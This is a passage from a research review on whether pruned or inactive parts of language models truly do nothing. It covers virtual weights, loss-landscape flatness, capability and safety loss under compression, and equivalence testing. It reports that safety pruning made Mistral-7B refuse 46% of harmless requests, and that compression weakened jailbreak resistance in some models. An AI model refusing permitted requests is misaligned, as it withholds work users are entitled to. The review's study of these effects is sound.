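Helpfulness takes much more compute to measure, so they estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, using a billion tokens for each. Of these, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% were dead, meaning they had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average, though many averages were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. In total, the helpful weights in the sample helped about 13 times as much as the harmful ones hurt. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, which makes sense, since training corrects a harmful connection more strongly when it has a large effect on the output.

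With a billion tokens, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant, so the researchers also compared effects with a tolerance. They counted a weight as practically zero at a given tolerance only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within it. A uniform guess over the vocabulary would have a loss of 8.32 nats, and the model's loss is 3.38, so the weights together reduce the loss by 4.94 nats, an average of about 0.000000015 nats for each of the 331 million virtual weights. Keeping most of this benefit takes far fewer weights than keeping every helpful one. Adding up the individual effects suggests that 2.4% of the weights would provide 90% of the benefit and 13.6% would provide 99%, although the effects may not add up this way when many weights are removed at once.

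The results are for a one-layer model with only 2.9 million weights, trained on English and code, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. Larger models have normalisation and many more layers, both of which make virtual weights harder to define and score. The averages are taken over training text, so a connection that matters on one token in a billion would look useless. The analysis also leaves out part of the model, because the transcoder that describes its MLP is imperfect and the researchers did not score its errors.

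Engineers can't delete a single virtual weight from the real model. To remove the connection from "IN" to "utions", they would have to change the numbers that represent "IN" or "utions", which would change their connections to other tokens too. The finding therefore justifies leaving the weight out of an explanation of what the model has learned, but it doesn't provide a way to make the model smaller. It is less clear whether the finding justifies ignoring such weights for safety. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less than real weights for alignment, but say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model.

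### Flat directions

A flat direction is a way of changing the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. A network can have flat directions even if every weight matters. Suppose a model's output is $a\times b$, with $a=2$ and $b=3$, and the right answer is 6, so the error is $(ab-6)^2$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the error at 0, but setting either to zero raises it to 36. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) describes the same arrangement in attention heads, where only the product of two weight matrices affects the output.

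A curvature score can also fail in this example. Optimal Brain Damage gives both weights a score of 36, which is exactly right. However, the Hessian has no curvature in the direction where $a$ falls by 2 and $b$ rises by 3. Optimal Brain Surgeon would therefore predict that deleting $a$ barely raises the error if $b$ rises to 6, when in fact the output would be 0 and the error 36. The error stays unchanged only along the curve $ab=6$, which never reaches $a=0$. Because the Hessian usually has directions without curvature, which make its inverse undefined, Hassibi and Stork added a small constant to it. This makes the calculation possible and discourages large jumps, but it doesn't account for the bend in the curve.

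Some directions have almost no curvature and yet are not flat. Bushnaq and colleagues use the example

$$L(w)=c^2w^2+w^4$$

where $w$ is a weight's distance from its trained value and $c$ is small. If $c$ is 0.01, the curvature predicts that moving the weight by 1 will cost 0.0001, but it costs 1.0001. Deleting a weight moves it all the way to zero, so a method that examines only the immediate neighbourhood can badly underestimate the damage.

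Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, deals with loss functions like these. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use it to measure how much freedom the weights have around a trained solution. They consider $V(\epsilon)$, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. In simple cases it follows

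$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, an ordinary bowl, $\lambda$ is 1. If it is $w_1^2w_2^4$, $\lambda$ is ¼. Making the tolerance 16 times smaller shrinks the volume 16-fold in the first case but only halves it in the second.

The Hessian of $w_1^2w_2^4$ is zero at the minimum where both weights are zero, but the weights still matter together. Either can change freely while the other stays at zero, but moving both to 1 raises the loss to 1. In ordinary cases $\lambda$ is half the number of weights that matter, so Bushnaq and colleagues use $2\lambda$ as an effective parameter count. Here that count is ½, compared with 2 actual weights and a Hessian rank (the number of independent directions with curvature) of 0. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves an inequality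 between the Hessian's rank and $\lambda$.

Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by adding noise to the weights near the trained solution and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Their estimates were accurate in a simplified type of network, with up to 100 million weights, for which the true $\lambda$ is known. The true $\lambda$ is unknown for ordinary networks, so they recommend comparing estimates between similar models.

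Bushnaq and colleagues note two further problems with using the coefficient to find unused parts. Two networks can have the same average loss but compute different functions, so the researchers propose measuring how far the outputs move from the original model's instead of using the loss. The result also depends on how large a difference one ignores. In their example with $c^2w^2+w^4$, the effective parameter count is 1 for very small changes in loss and ½ for larger ones. They consider how to choose the cut-off an open problem.

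Turner, Wu and Batson acknowledge that effectiveness is a local quadratic estimate and doesn't capture this geometry. This weakens their scores more than their main results, because they also removed weights and measured the loss directly. The learning coefficient can't replace their scores, because it describes the freedom in a whole set of weights and doesn't score individual connections.

Averaging curvature over a dataset can hide weights that matter for only a few inputs, and a more accurate curvature estimate alone would not fix this. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) split a model's MLP weight matrices into components and estimated each one's average curvature over a dataset. The components with the least curvature were the most likely to be involved in reciting memorised training text word for word. A component that matters for one memorised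 passage and little else would have low average curvature, so a method that deletes the lowest-curvature components first would delete it early.

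## What do pruned models lose that average scores do not show?

Researchers usually judge a pruned model by an average, such as its perplexity on sample text or its accuracy on a large test. An average can hide a severe loss in a small part of the test. If 2% of the questions concern rare facts, a drop in accuracy on those questions from 80% to 20% lowers overall accuracy by only 1.2 points.

In an early example, Hooker, Courville and colleagues found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) that compressing image classifiers lowered their average accuracy only slightly but made them fail first on rare and unusual images. One possible reason is that pruning scores are averaged over sample data and so undervalue weights that only a few inputs need. If that were the whole explanation, damaging weights without using the scores would not harm rare knowledge more than common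 knowledge.

### Random damage removes the same abilities as pruning

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight language models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights in seven ways. Four of these do not depend on what the weights do: adding random noise to them, setting random weights to zero, silencing random neurons and removing random layers. The other three are compression methods. Wanda and SparseGPT prune weights by score, while GPTQ keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits. Wang and Bagci fixed their predictions and pass marks before running each test (preregistration).

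Each model attempted 16 tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word and answering science questions. It did so in four formats:

- choosing the most probable of a few candidate answers
- writing the answer alone
- writing the answer inside a JSON template, a standard format for data
- writing the answer twice, separated by a comma.

Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare these tests, because guessing earns 50% on a question with two options and almost nothing when the model has to write a number. The researchers therefore measured the share of ability that each model kept:

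$$c(d)=\frac{a(d)-\kappa}{a(0)-\kappa}$$

Here $a(d)$ is the accuracy at damage strength $d$, $a(0)$ is the intact model's accuracy, and $\kappa$ is the accuracy from guessing. A fall from 90% to 70% removes half of the model's accuracy above guessing on a two-option test, but only 22% of it on a test where guessing scores 0%.

They then fitted a simple law to each combination of model and damage:

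$$c(d)\approx e^{-n\,h(d)}$$

The number $n$ is how fragile the task is, and $h(d)$ is how much harm the damage does overall. If $h$ is 0.5, a task with $n=1$ keeps 61% of its ability and a task with $n=2$ keeps 37%. Two kinds of damage make the tasks fail in the same order if they give the same pattern of $n$. This table compares the patterns, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement:

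| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of random damage, same model | 0.90 |
| Same random damage, different models | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Compression and random damage, same model | 0.88 |
| Wanda, different models | 0.92 |
| SparseGPT, different models | 0.93 |
| GPTQ, different models | 0.10 |

The correlation between compression and random damage was still 0.73 without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, so a few very easy or very hard tasks did not produce this agreement on their own. Shuffling the task labels rarely gave a correlation above 0.18.

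The averaging in pruning scores therefore can't be the main reason pruned models lose some abilities before others. The result also limits what we can infer about the deleted weights from a lost ability. If a pruned model can no longer answer history questions, the deleted weights did not necessarily store any history, because random noise removes the same ability at about the same stage.

There are two important exceptions. Under GPTQ, the order of failure matched each model's own order under random damage but differed between models, so the preregistered prediction failed, although only six pairs of models were available for that comparison. The order also didn't hold for long answers. Tests of step-by-step maths, coding, instruction following and function calling covered four models, under noise and under Wanda. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same position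 in the order under both, short of the 12 required. Maths became relatively more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. The findings therefore apply to short answers and provide little evidence about the long tasks that people now give to AI agents.

### Narrow margins and rare answers

Wang and Bagci found that the best predictor of a task's fragility was the intact model's answer margin, which is the log-probability of the correct candidate minus that of the most likely wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin accounted for a median of 63% of the variation between tasks. Intact accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of seven models.

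There is a plausible reason for this. Suppose damage adds a random disturbance of typical size $\sigma$ to the margin, and the answer survives as long as the disturbance does not wipe out the margin. Whether a task with typical margin $\mu$ survives then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. The exponential law above is compatible with that only if

$$n\propto\mu^{-\beta}$$

for some number $\beta$. The median estimate of $\beta$ was 1.95, although the models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07. If $\beta$ is 2, halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile, so under damage that would have left it 61% of its ability, it keeps only 14%. On this account, many weights each add a little to the lead of the right answer over its rivals, and an answer with a small lead is the first to lose it.

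Rare facts may be vulnerable for the same reason, if models hold them by smaller margins. The researchers counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, an open collection of 2.6 trillion tokens that stood in for the models' undisclosed training data. Among questions the intact model got right, those with rarer answers tended to fail sooner. The median rank correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for a set of science questions. It was only 0.08 when the model had to look up a code given in the prompt, so frequency matters mainly for facts the model has to remember. The effect appeared under all seven kinds of damage.

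These regularities allow useful forecasts. Facts that survived random damage also tended to survive Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, with rank correlations of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.58. A second forecast predicted how much accuracy each of 12 tasks would keep after compression, using the other four tasks to estimate the overall damage. Its median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 for a forecast in which every ability shrinks by the same fraction. The error exceeded the preregistered limit of 10 points, but two runs of the same random damage differed by nearly 12 points, so a much better forecast may not be possible. Forecasts with errors this large can help decide which abilities to check, but they can't replace the check. Fragility measured on other families of models worked almost as well as fragility measured on the model itself.

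### Obscure subjects and rare answers

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, seem to have found the opposite. They applied 11 compression methods to three models of eight to nine billion weights and asked factual questions about entities of high, medium and low popularity. The compressed models were still most accurate on popular entities, except where compression had ruined the model, but they kept a larger share of the intact model's accuracy on obscure ones. When the researchers deleted a fixed number of weights from every small block, the share of accuracy kept was 23 to 40 percentage points above the overall share for obscure entities and 4 to 14 points below it for popular ones.

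Wang and Bagci propose two reasons for the conflict. One is that the popularity of the subject differs from the frequency of the answer. A question about the birthplace of a little-known footballer has an obscure subject but may have a very common answer, such as "France". They could separate the two in the data on capitals. Among countries mentioned equally often, facts about those with more frequently mentioned capitals survived longer, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70. The frequency of the country made little difference among capitals mentioned equally often, with correlations of −0.22 to 0.18.

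The other reason is that some right answers are lucky. A model that doesn't know the footballer may say "France" by default and sometimes be right, and damaged models favour common answers. An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison:

| | Obscure subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before pruning | 10 (4 known, 6 lucky) | 60 (54 known, 6 lucky) |
| Right answers after pruning | 7 (1 known, 6 lucky) | 33 (27 known, 6 lucky) |
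| Share of right answers kept | 70% | 55% |
| Share of known facts kept | 25% | 50% |

The model has lost more of what it knew about obscure subjects, but its accuracy suggests that it has lost less.

This reconciliation is plausible, but Wang and Bagci did not test it on the other study's data. Wu and colleagues also tracked individual answers that the intact model got right. After they removed 5% of the layers, 19% of those answers became wrong for obscure entities, compared with 38% to 40% for other entities. The pattern therefore remains when only previously correct answers are counted, so the explanation must depend on lucky guesses or the frequency of the answers. The pattern was also less consistent on their second set of questions.

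A third comparison favours the view that rare knowledge is more easily lost. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 35 versions of six models and found that they usually kept broad academic knowledge better than specialised knowledge about particular characters and roles. The gap was modest in models whose weights were stored in fewer bits and wider in pruned models. The tests for the two kinds of knowledge also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than Wang and Bagci's comparison within a single task. Counting how often the answers to Wu and colleagues' questions appear in a large text collection would probably settle the disagreement.

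Models give little sign that they have lost a fact. Wu and colleagues found that, under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence in newly wrong answers stayed around 0.4 to 0.6 after they adjusted the confidence scores to match accuracy.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

Many standard tests ask a model to choose between listed options, but users usually want it to produce an answer. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions both ways. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with the pruning method Wanda and tested the pruned model in nine languages. Pruning harmed some languages much more than others, which gave them many failures to study. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

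One study began with questions that the intact model answered correctly both when choosing an answer and when writing one. After pruning, the model could still choose the right answer but no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. It failed very few questions in both formats. The average drop, as a share of the accuracy that each format had to lose, was 0.21 for written answers, 0.10 for written answers when the prompt listed candidates, and 0.05 for choosing.

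After pruning, the right answer often still ranked near the top. For one question about when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", but the first token of the original answer still ranked third. Across all the questions that the pruned model could answer only when given options to choose from, the median rank of that token was 3.5. With ten random attempts per question, the share of questions with at least one right answer was 57.0% before pruning and 56.3% after, while accuracy on the single most probable answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. Adding a worked example to the prompt reduced the loss from pruning in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

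Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning often demotes an answer instead of erasing it, which fits the idea that fragile answers have small margins. But each prompt included a passage to answer from, so the experiment tested whether the model could find and state an answer, and it is weaker evidence about facts that the model has to remember. In Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion weights, however, pruning harmed the ability to choose an answer at least as much as the ability to write one. Size may not be the reason, because pruning harmed writing more than choosing in the small model Phi-3-mini, as it did in the larger Qwen models.

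Wang and Bagci found a similar gap under random damage. Writing an answer was typically 1.5 times as fragile as choosing one, using the JSON template was 2.5 times as fragile, and writing the template twice was 8 times as fragile. Much of the extra fragility in the last two tasks came from the template. When they accepted a right answer anywhere in the output, the ratios fell to 1.45, 1.64 and 1.93. A strict test of formatted output can therefore overstate how much knowledge a pruned model has lost, and a multiple-choice test can understate how often the model will fail a user.

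Guessing can also distort comparisons between abilities. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven compression techniques and concluded that they largely preserve knowledge while damaging reasoning. In one test, using Wanda to delete two weights out of every four in Llama-3.1-8B cut accuracy from 61.4% to 27.6% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options, and from 76.8% to 4.4% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Guessing alone earns 25% on MMLU, so the model kept only 7% of its above-chance accuracy there, close to the 6% it kept on GSM8K. Without that correction, it would appear to have kept 45% on MMLU. With a less restrictive pattern of pruning that also removed half the weights, the model kept 43% on MMLU after correction and 25% on GSM8K, so correcting for guessing narrowed the gap but did not close it.

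### When every head in a circuit survives

Checking that the parts of a known circuit are still in place does not show that the circuit still works. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed attention heads or neurons from GPT-2 small, either at random or according to the size of their weights, and tested the indirect object task on 300 sentences. The intact model favoured the right name 94.8% of the time. These are the results of removing 30% of the heads or neurons:

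| Parts removed | Right name favoured | Average logit difference | Perplexity on simple stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 |
| Neurons, by weight size | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 |
| Neurons, at random | 35.6% | −0.90 | 102.1 |
| Heads, by weight size | 51.4% | 0.20 | 23.4 |
| Heads, at random | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 |

In the second row, all 26 heads of the circuit were untouched, but the model did much worse than chance because it systematically favored the wrong name. The name movers, which normally attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, attended to "John" instead. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. The name movers' combined direct contribution to the logit difference fell from +3.58 to −1.10. They still copied names, but the information that determined which name they copied had changed, presumably because earlier neurons help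 to supply it.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka present this as damage that ordinary measures can miss. A check for missing heads can miss it, but perplexity rose more than sixfold, which made the harm obvious. Perplexity did rank the damage wrongly, because it rated removing heads at random as almost twice as bad as removing neurons by weight size, although removing the neurons did far more harm on this task.

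The paper is also inconsistent about which neurons it removed. It describes the method as removing those with the smallest weights, but its explanation of the results relies on removing those with the largest. The harm would be a reason not to treat small weights as unimportant if the removed neurons had the smallest weights, but it would be expected if they had the largest. The experiment also set the neurons' outputs to zero, so part of the harm may come from losing their usual output levels.

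The choice of task changes which parts look expendable. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also tested the model on sentences that require a later year than the one given, and the intact model scored 94.0%. Removing 30% of the heads by weight size reduced accuracy to 66.1%, while removing 30% of the neurons by the same criterion reduced it to 0.2%.

Perplexity and KL divergence are convenient because they don't require questions with known answers. Wang and Bagci tested whether either could predict how much ability a damaged model had lost, fitting the relationship on seven models and applying it to the eighth. Both did worse than predicting the average loss of ability. A third signal, how often the model broke the format when writing an answer twice, did better but explained only 38% of the variation. Measuring what a pruned model has lost therefore requires asking it questions and checking the answers.

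### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a compressed model's general ability is a poor guide to whether that training survives. von Rad and colleagues scored the safety of 17 compressed models by how well they resisted prompts designed to get round their safety training, refused misuse and avoided refusing harmless requests. Scores ranged from 72 to 102, where 100 means no change from the intact model. After Wanda pruned half its weights, Llama-3.1-8B kept only 40% of its reasoning score but had a safety score of 101. Qwen-2.5-7B, pruned the same way, kept 79% of its reasoning score but had a safety score of 77. Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between safety and general performance was −0.04. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but the examples show that good performance doesn't guarantee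 preserved safety.

A damaged model can also look safe because it no longer makes sense. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, separated the two in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They used another AI model to sort its replies to harmful requests:

| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent reply | Coherent harmful reply |
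|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

Pruning half the weights slightly reduced the model's harmful replies, but its refusal rate also fell to just over half its original level. Counting only harmful replies would therefore make the pruned model seem slightly safer. The intact model was not very safe to begin with, so these figures may not apply to models with stronger safety training.

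Elluru and colleagues then looked for the parts responsible for refusal. They pruned half the weights in only the 30 components whose activity seemed most important for it. The model gave coherent refusals to 32.5% of requests, compared with 32.6% when they pruned random sets of 30 components. The components that looked most important were therefore no more critical than others under this kind of damage. Refusal may depend on many components, or the method for ranking them may have been poor.

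Pruning can improve safety behaviour when that is its purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed about 3% of the weights of Mistral-7B, chosen because they were more involved in unsafe replies than in safe ones. The share of unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%. But the model refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13. Some of the safety gain may come from the model refusing more requests of any kind. The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary compression, which removes far more weights without considering safety. More generally, weights with little effect on capability scores can matter for safety behaviour.

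Pruning can change social bias in either direction. *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) used two tests that include questions with too little information to answer, such as which of two people is likely to fail a driving test. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. After the pruning method Wanda removed one weight in four from Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy rose from 30.1% to 42.0% on one test and fell from 76.4% to 68.2% on the other. With the same method, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 61.5% on the first test and rose from 86.3% to 87.5% on the second.

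A stable score on one test can hide changes that cancel out. Wu and colleagues removed 15% of the layers of a Llama model and found that its preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 7 percentage points for men and fell by about 9 for women, which left the average almost unchanged.

Proskurina and colleagues also changed SparseGPT's score so that it counts any change in how the model treats pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 8.17 and scored 35.6% on the first bias test when pruned with ordinary SparseGPT, compared with 8.19 and 60.5% with the revised version. The revision changes both which weights are removed and how the remaining ones are adjusted, so the gain may not come from the choice of weights alone. The two perplexities are too close to give a reason to prefer either pruned model.

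## How much testing shows that an effect is absent, and can a test cover every input?

Researchers often conclude that a component does nothing because ablating it made no statistically significant difference. By convention, a difference is significant if one at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A nonsignificant difference may mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect it.

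Medical statisticians have complained about this mistake for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested 1,800. It therefore had only a 5% chance of a significant result if one treatment was better by the amount that mattered to doctors. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. In another case, only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack showed a significant benefit. The trials' combined results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but doctors took a long time to recognize this benefit.

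### Equivalence testing

Showing that an effect is negligible requires a test that starts from the opposite assumption. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, researchers should first fix and justify the tolerance, $\varepsilon$. The test then assumes that the true average effect, $\Delta$, is at least that large in one direction or the other, and the data have to overturn the assumption:

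$$H_0: |\Delta|\ge\varepsilon \quad\text{against}\quad H_1: |\Delta|<\varepsilon$$

The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of $\varepsilon$ or more and one to rule out a fall of that size. Both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ (*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, 2026). The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

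Suppose a researcher replaces one attention head's output with its output on other text and measures the change in loss on 100 passages. The tolerance, fixed beforehand, is 0.001 nats. The loss rises by 0.0004 nats on average, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.01 across passages, so the standard error of the average is 0.01/√100 = 0.001. The researcher then repeats the experiment with 10,000 passages and gets the same average and standard deviation:

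| Passages | 95% interval (nats) | Significant? | 90% interval (nats) | Inside ±0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.0016 to 0.0024 | No | −0.0012 to 0.0020 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 to 0.0006 | Yes | 0.0002 to 0.0006 | Yes |

The small experiment finds no significant effect, but it can't rule out an effect twice the size of the tolerance. The large experiment finds a significant effect and shows that it is negligible. Using significance to decide whether the head matters would therefore mean dismissing the head without enough evidence after the small experiment, and treating it as important after the large one despite evidence that its effect is negligible.

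If the head's true average effect were exactly zero, the researcher would need about 860 passages for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, and halving the tolerance would quadruple that number. When the measure is KL divergence, which is never negative, only the upper end of the interval matters.

A small change in tolerance can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of models that differed in how they send tokens to blocks of neurons. Five pairs counted as equivalent at a tolerance of 0.02 nats, and all ten did at 0.03 and 0.05. The 0.05 tolerance is probably too generous, because it would also have counted a model with a different type of router as equivalent. The study included that model to check that the test could detect a difference, and its loss was 0.033 nats lower than the best of the others (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041).

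Researchers can also report the smallest tolerance at which the test would pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, did this so that its result would not depend on a tolerance the researchers had picked. Readers still have to judge whether that figure is small enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures only as limits on how large the effect could be, and counts a result as inconclusive if the limit is larger than any defensible tolerance.

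An equivalence test also can't detect a badly built experiment. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined a natural way to zero one head in code, which doesn't isolate the head because it acts after the layer has mixed the outputs of all its heads. On a copying task, its measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A researcher could therefore obtain a narrow interval around zero for the wrong intervention.

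### What an average can hide

The definition of nonfunction given earlier requires a small effect on every input, but an equivalence test on an average shows only that the average effect is small. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million and changes nothing on the others. If the model had given the right answer a probability of 90% on that token, the ablation would lower it to 0.6%. The average rise is 0.000005 nats, 200 times smaller than the tolerance in the example above, so the neuron should pass the test. Yet over a trillion tokens of use, the ablation would raise the loss by 5 nats on about a million of them.

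A test on 100,000 tokens would include none of these tokens about 90% of the time. Every measured change would then be zero, so the confidence interval would have zero width and exclude the true average.

KL divergence allows a stronger conclusion. Because it is never negative, its true average limits how common large values are. For any threshold $t$,

$$P(D\ge t)\le \frac{\mathbb{E}[D]}{t}$$

By Markov's inequality, if the true average divergence is 0.001 nats, at most one token in 1,000 can have a divergence of 1 nat or more. This guarantee is weak, since it allows a billion such tokens in a trillion. It helps to report the largest effect as well as the average, and to test separately on the kinds of input where the part might matter, such as questions about rare facts.

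### Statistical tests of published circuits

A claim that a circuit carries out a task implies that the rest of the network isn't needed for it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Researchers had built two of them into small models by design and discovered the other four in trained models. Three of the tests set an ideal standard:

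- **Equivalence.** On a random example, the chance that the circuit alone outscores the full model should be close to even, between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any one connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing a connection from a randomly added path usually does.

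The two built-in circuits passed all three tests. A circuit that continues repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one that completes the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The indirect object circuit and a circuit for predicting a later year, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three. Even so, both matched the full model significantly better than random circuits 90% of the model's size.

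Despite its name, the equivalence test here reverses the procedure described above by assuming that the circuit and the model match. A circuit passes if the data don't contradict this assumption, so a small dataset makes passing easier. The independence test has the same weakness. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these two tests miss a real mismatch. Failing either test is therefore good evidence against a circuit, but passing is weak evidence for it.

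The minimality test rightly puts the burden of proof on the claim of nonfunction, because it treats a connection as necessary unless the data show otherwise. It compares the connection with a randomly added path, which Shi and colleagues assume does nothing useful. When they cumulatively removed connections, starting with the least important, they could remove about half of the later-year circuit and about 20% of the indirect object circuit with little change in how well each matched the model.

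A different set of examples can also produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on many inputs. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the average effect. With the kind of fast approximation most circuit searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average effect.

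They then redrew the examples at random 100 times, repeating the whole search each time. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits found for the same model and task had an average overlap of 0.561, where 1 means identical. In one case, changing two search settings reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. A connection's absence from a single published circuit may therefore be due to the choice of examples or settings.

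*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a method that proves a circuit would stay the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. The method abstains on components for which it can't prove this. The guarantee doesn't show that components outside the circuit have no effect.

### How often could a silent unit still fire?

A unit that has never activated in any test seems the easiest case. If it fires on a share $p$ of all tokens, the probability of seeing no firings in $n$ independent tokens is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

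$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It can be applied to a trillion tokens of use:

| Tokens tested without a firing | Highest plausible rate | Firings still possible in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3,000 |
| 1 trillion | 3 in a trillion | 3 |

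The rule assumes that the tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. Suppose the billion tokens come from a million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the neuron responds to a subject that fills whole documents. The test contains only a million independent samples, so the neuron could be active in up to 3 documents per million. A trillion tokens of use would contain a billion such documents, and the neuron could be active in up to 3,000 of them, or 3 million tokens.

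The rule also assumes that the inputs the network receives in use resemble the test data, which is the harder condition to meet. A test on a billion tokens of English web text doesn't bound how often a neuron will fire on Finnish medical records. It also doesn't bound how often the neuron will fire under attack, because an attacker searches for inputs that activate it instead of drawing inputs at random.

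### Dead latents and dead neurons

Papers on sparse autoencoders disagree about when to call a latent dead. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, define a dead latent as one that never activates on any input, as does *Aligned Training* (2026). Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, count a latent as dead if its strongest activation stays at or below a small threshold for 10,000 training steps, which cover 10 to 50 million tokens. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) use broader definitions that include latents that activate on fewer than about one token in 10,000.

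Under the broader definitions, a latent that fires on one token in 20,000 is dead, although it would fire 50 million times in a trillion tokens. By the rule of three, a latent that never fired in 10 million tokens could still fire up to 300,000 times in a trillion, and one that never fired in 50 million could fire up to 60,000 times. Latents for rare subjects are the most likely to be misclassified as dead.

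The choice of text also affects how many latents fire often enough to test. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained an autoencoder with 3,072 latents for searching medical documents and excluded from their interpretation tests any latent that fired too rarely. They could score 2,379 latents on the collection they trained on, but only 1,779 to 2,336 on five other collections.

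The papers also give different causes. Simon and colleagues blame the activity that the autoencoder receives. Suppose one number in that activity is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose weight on that number happens to start at −0.01 begins with −10 on every token, and the others can almost never raise it above zero. A silent latent also gets no training signal that could correct its weights. From this they derive the share of latents that begin training dead in this way:

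$$P(\text{dead})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad C=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)$$

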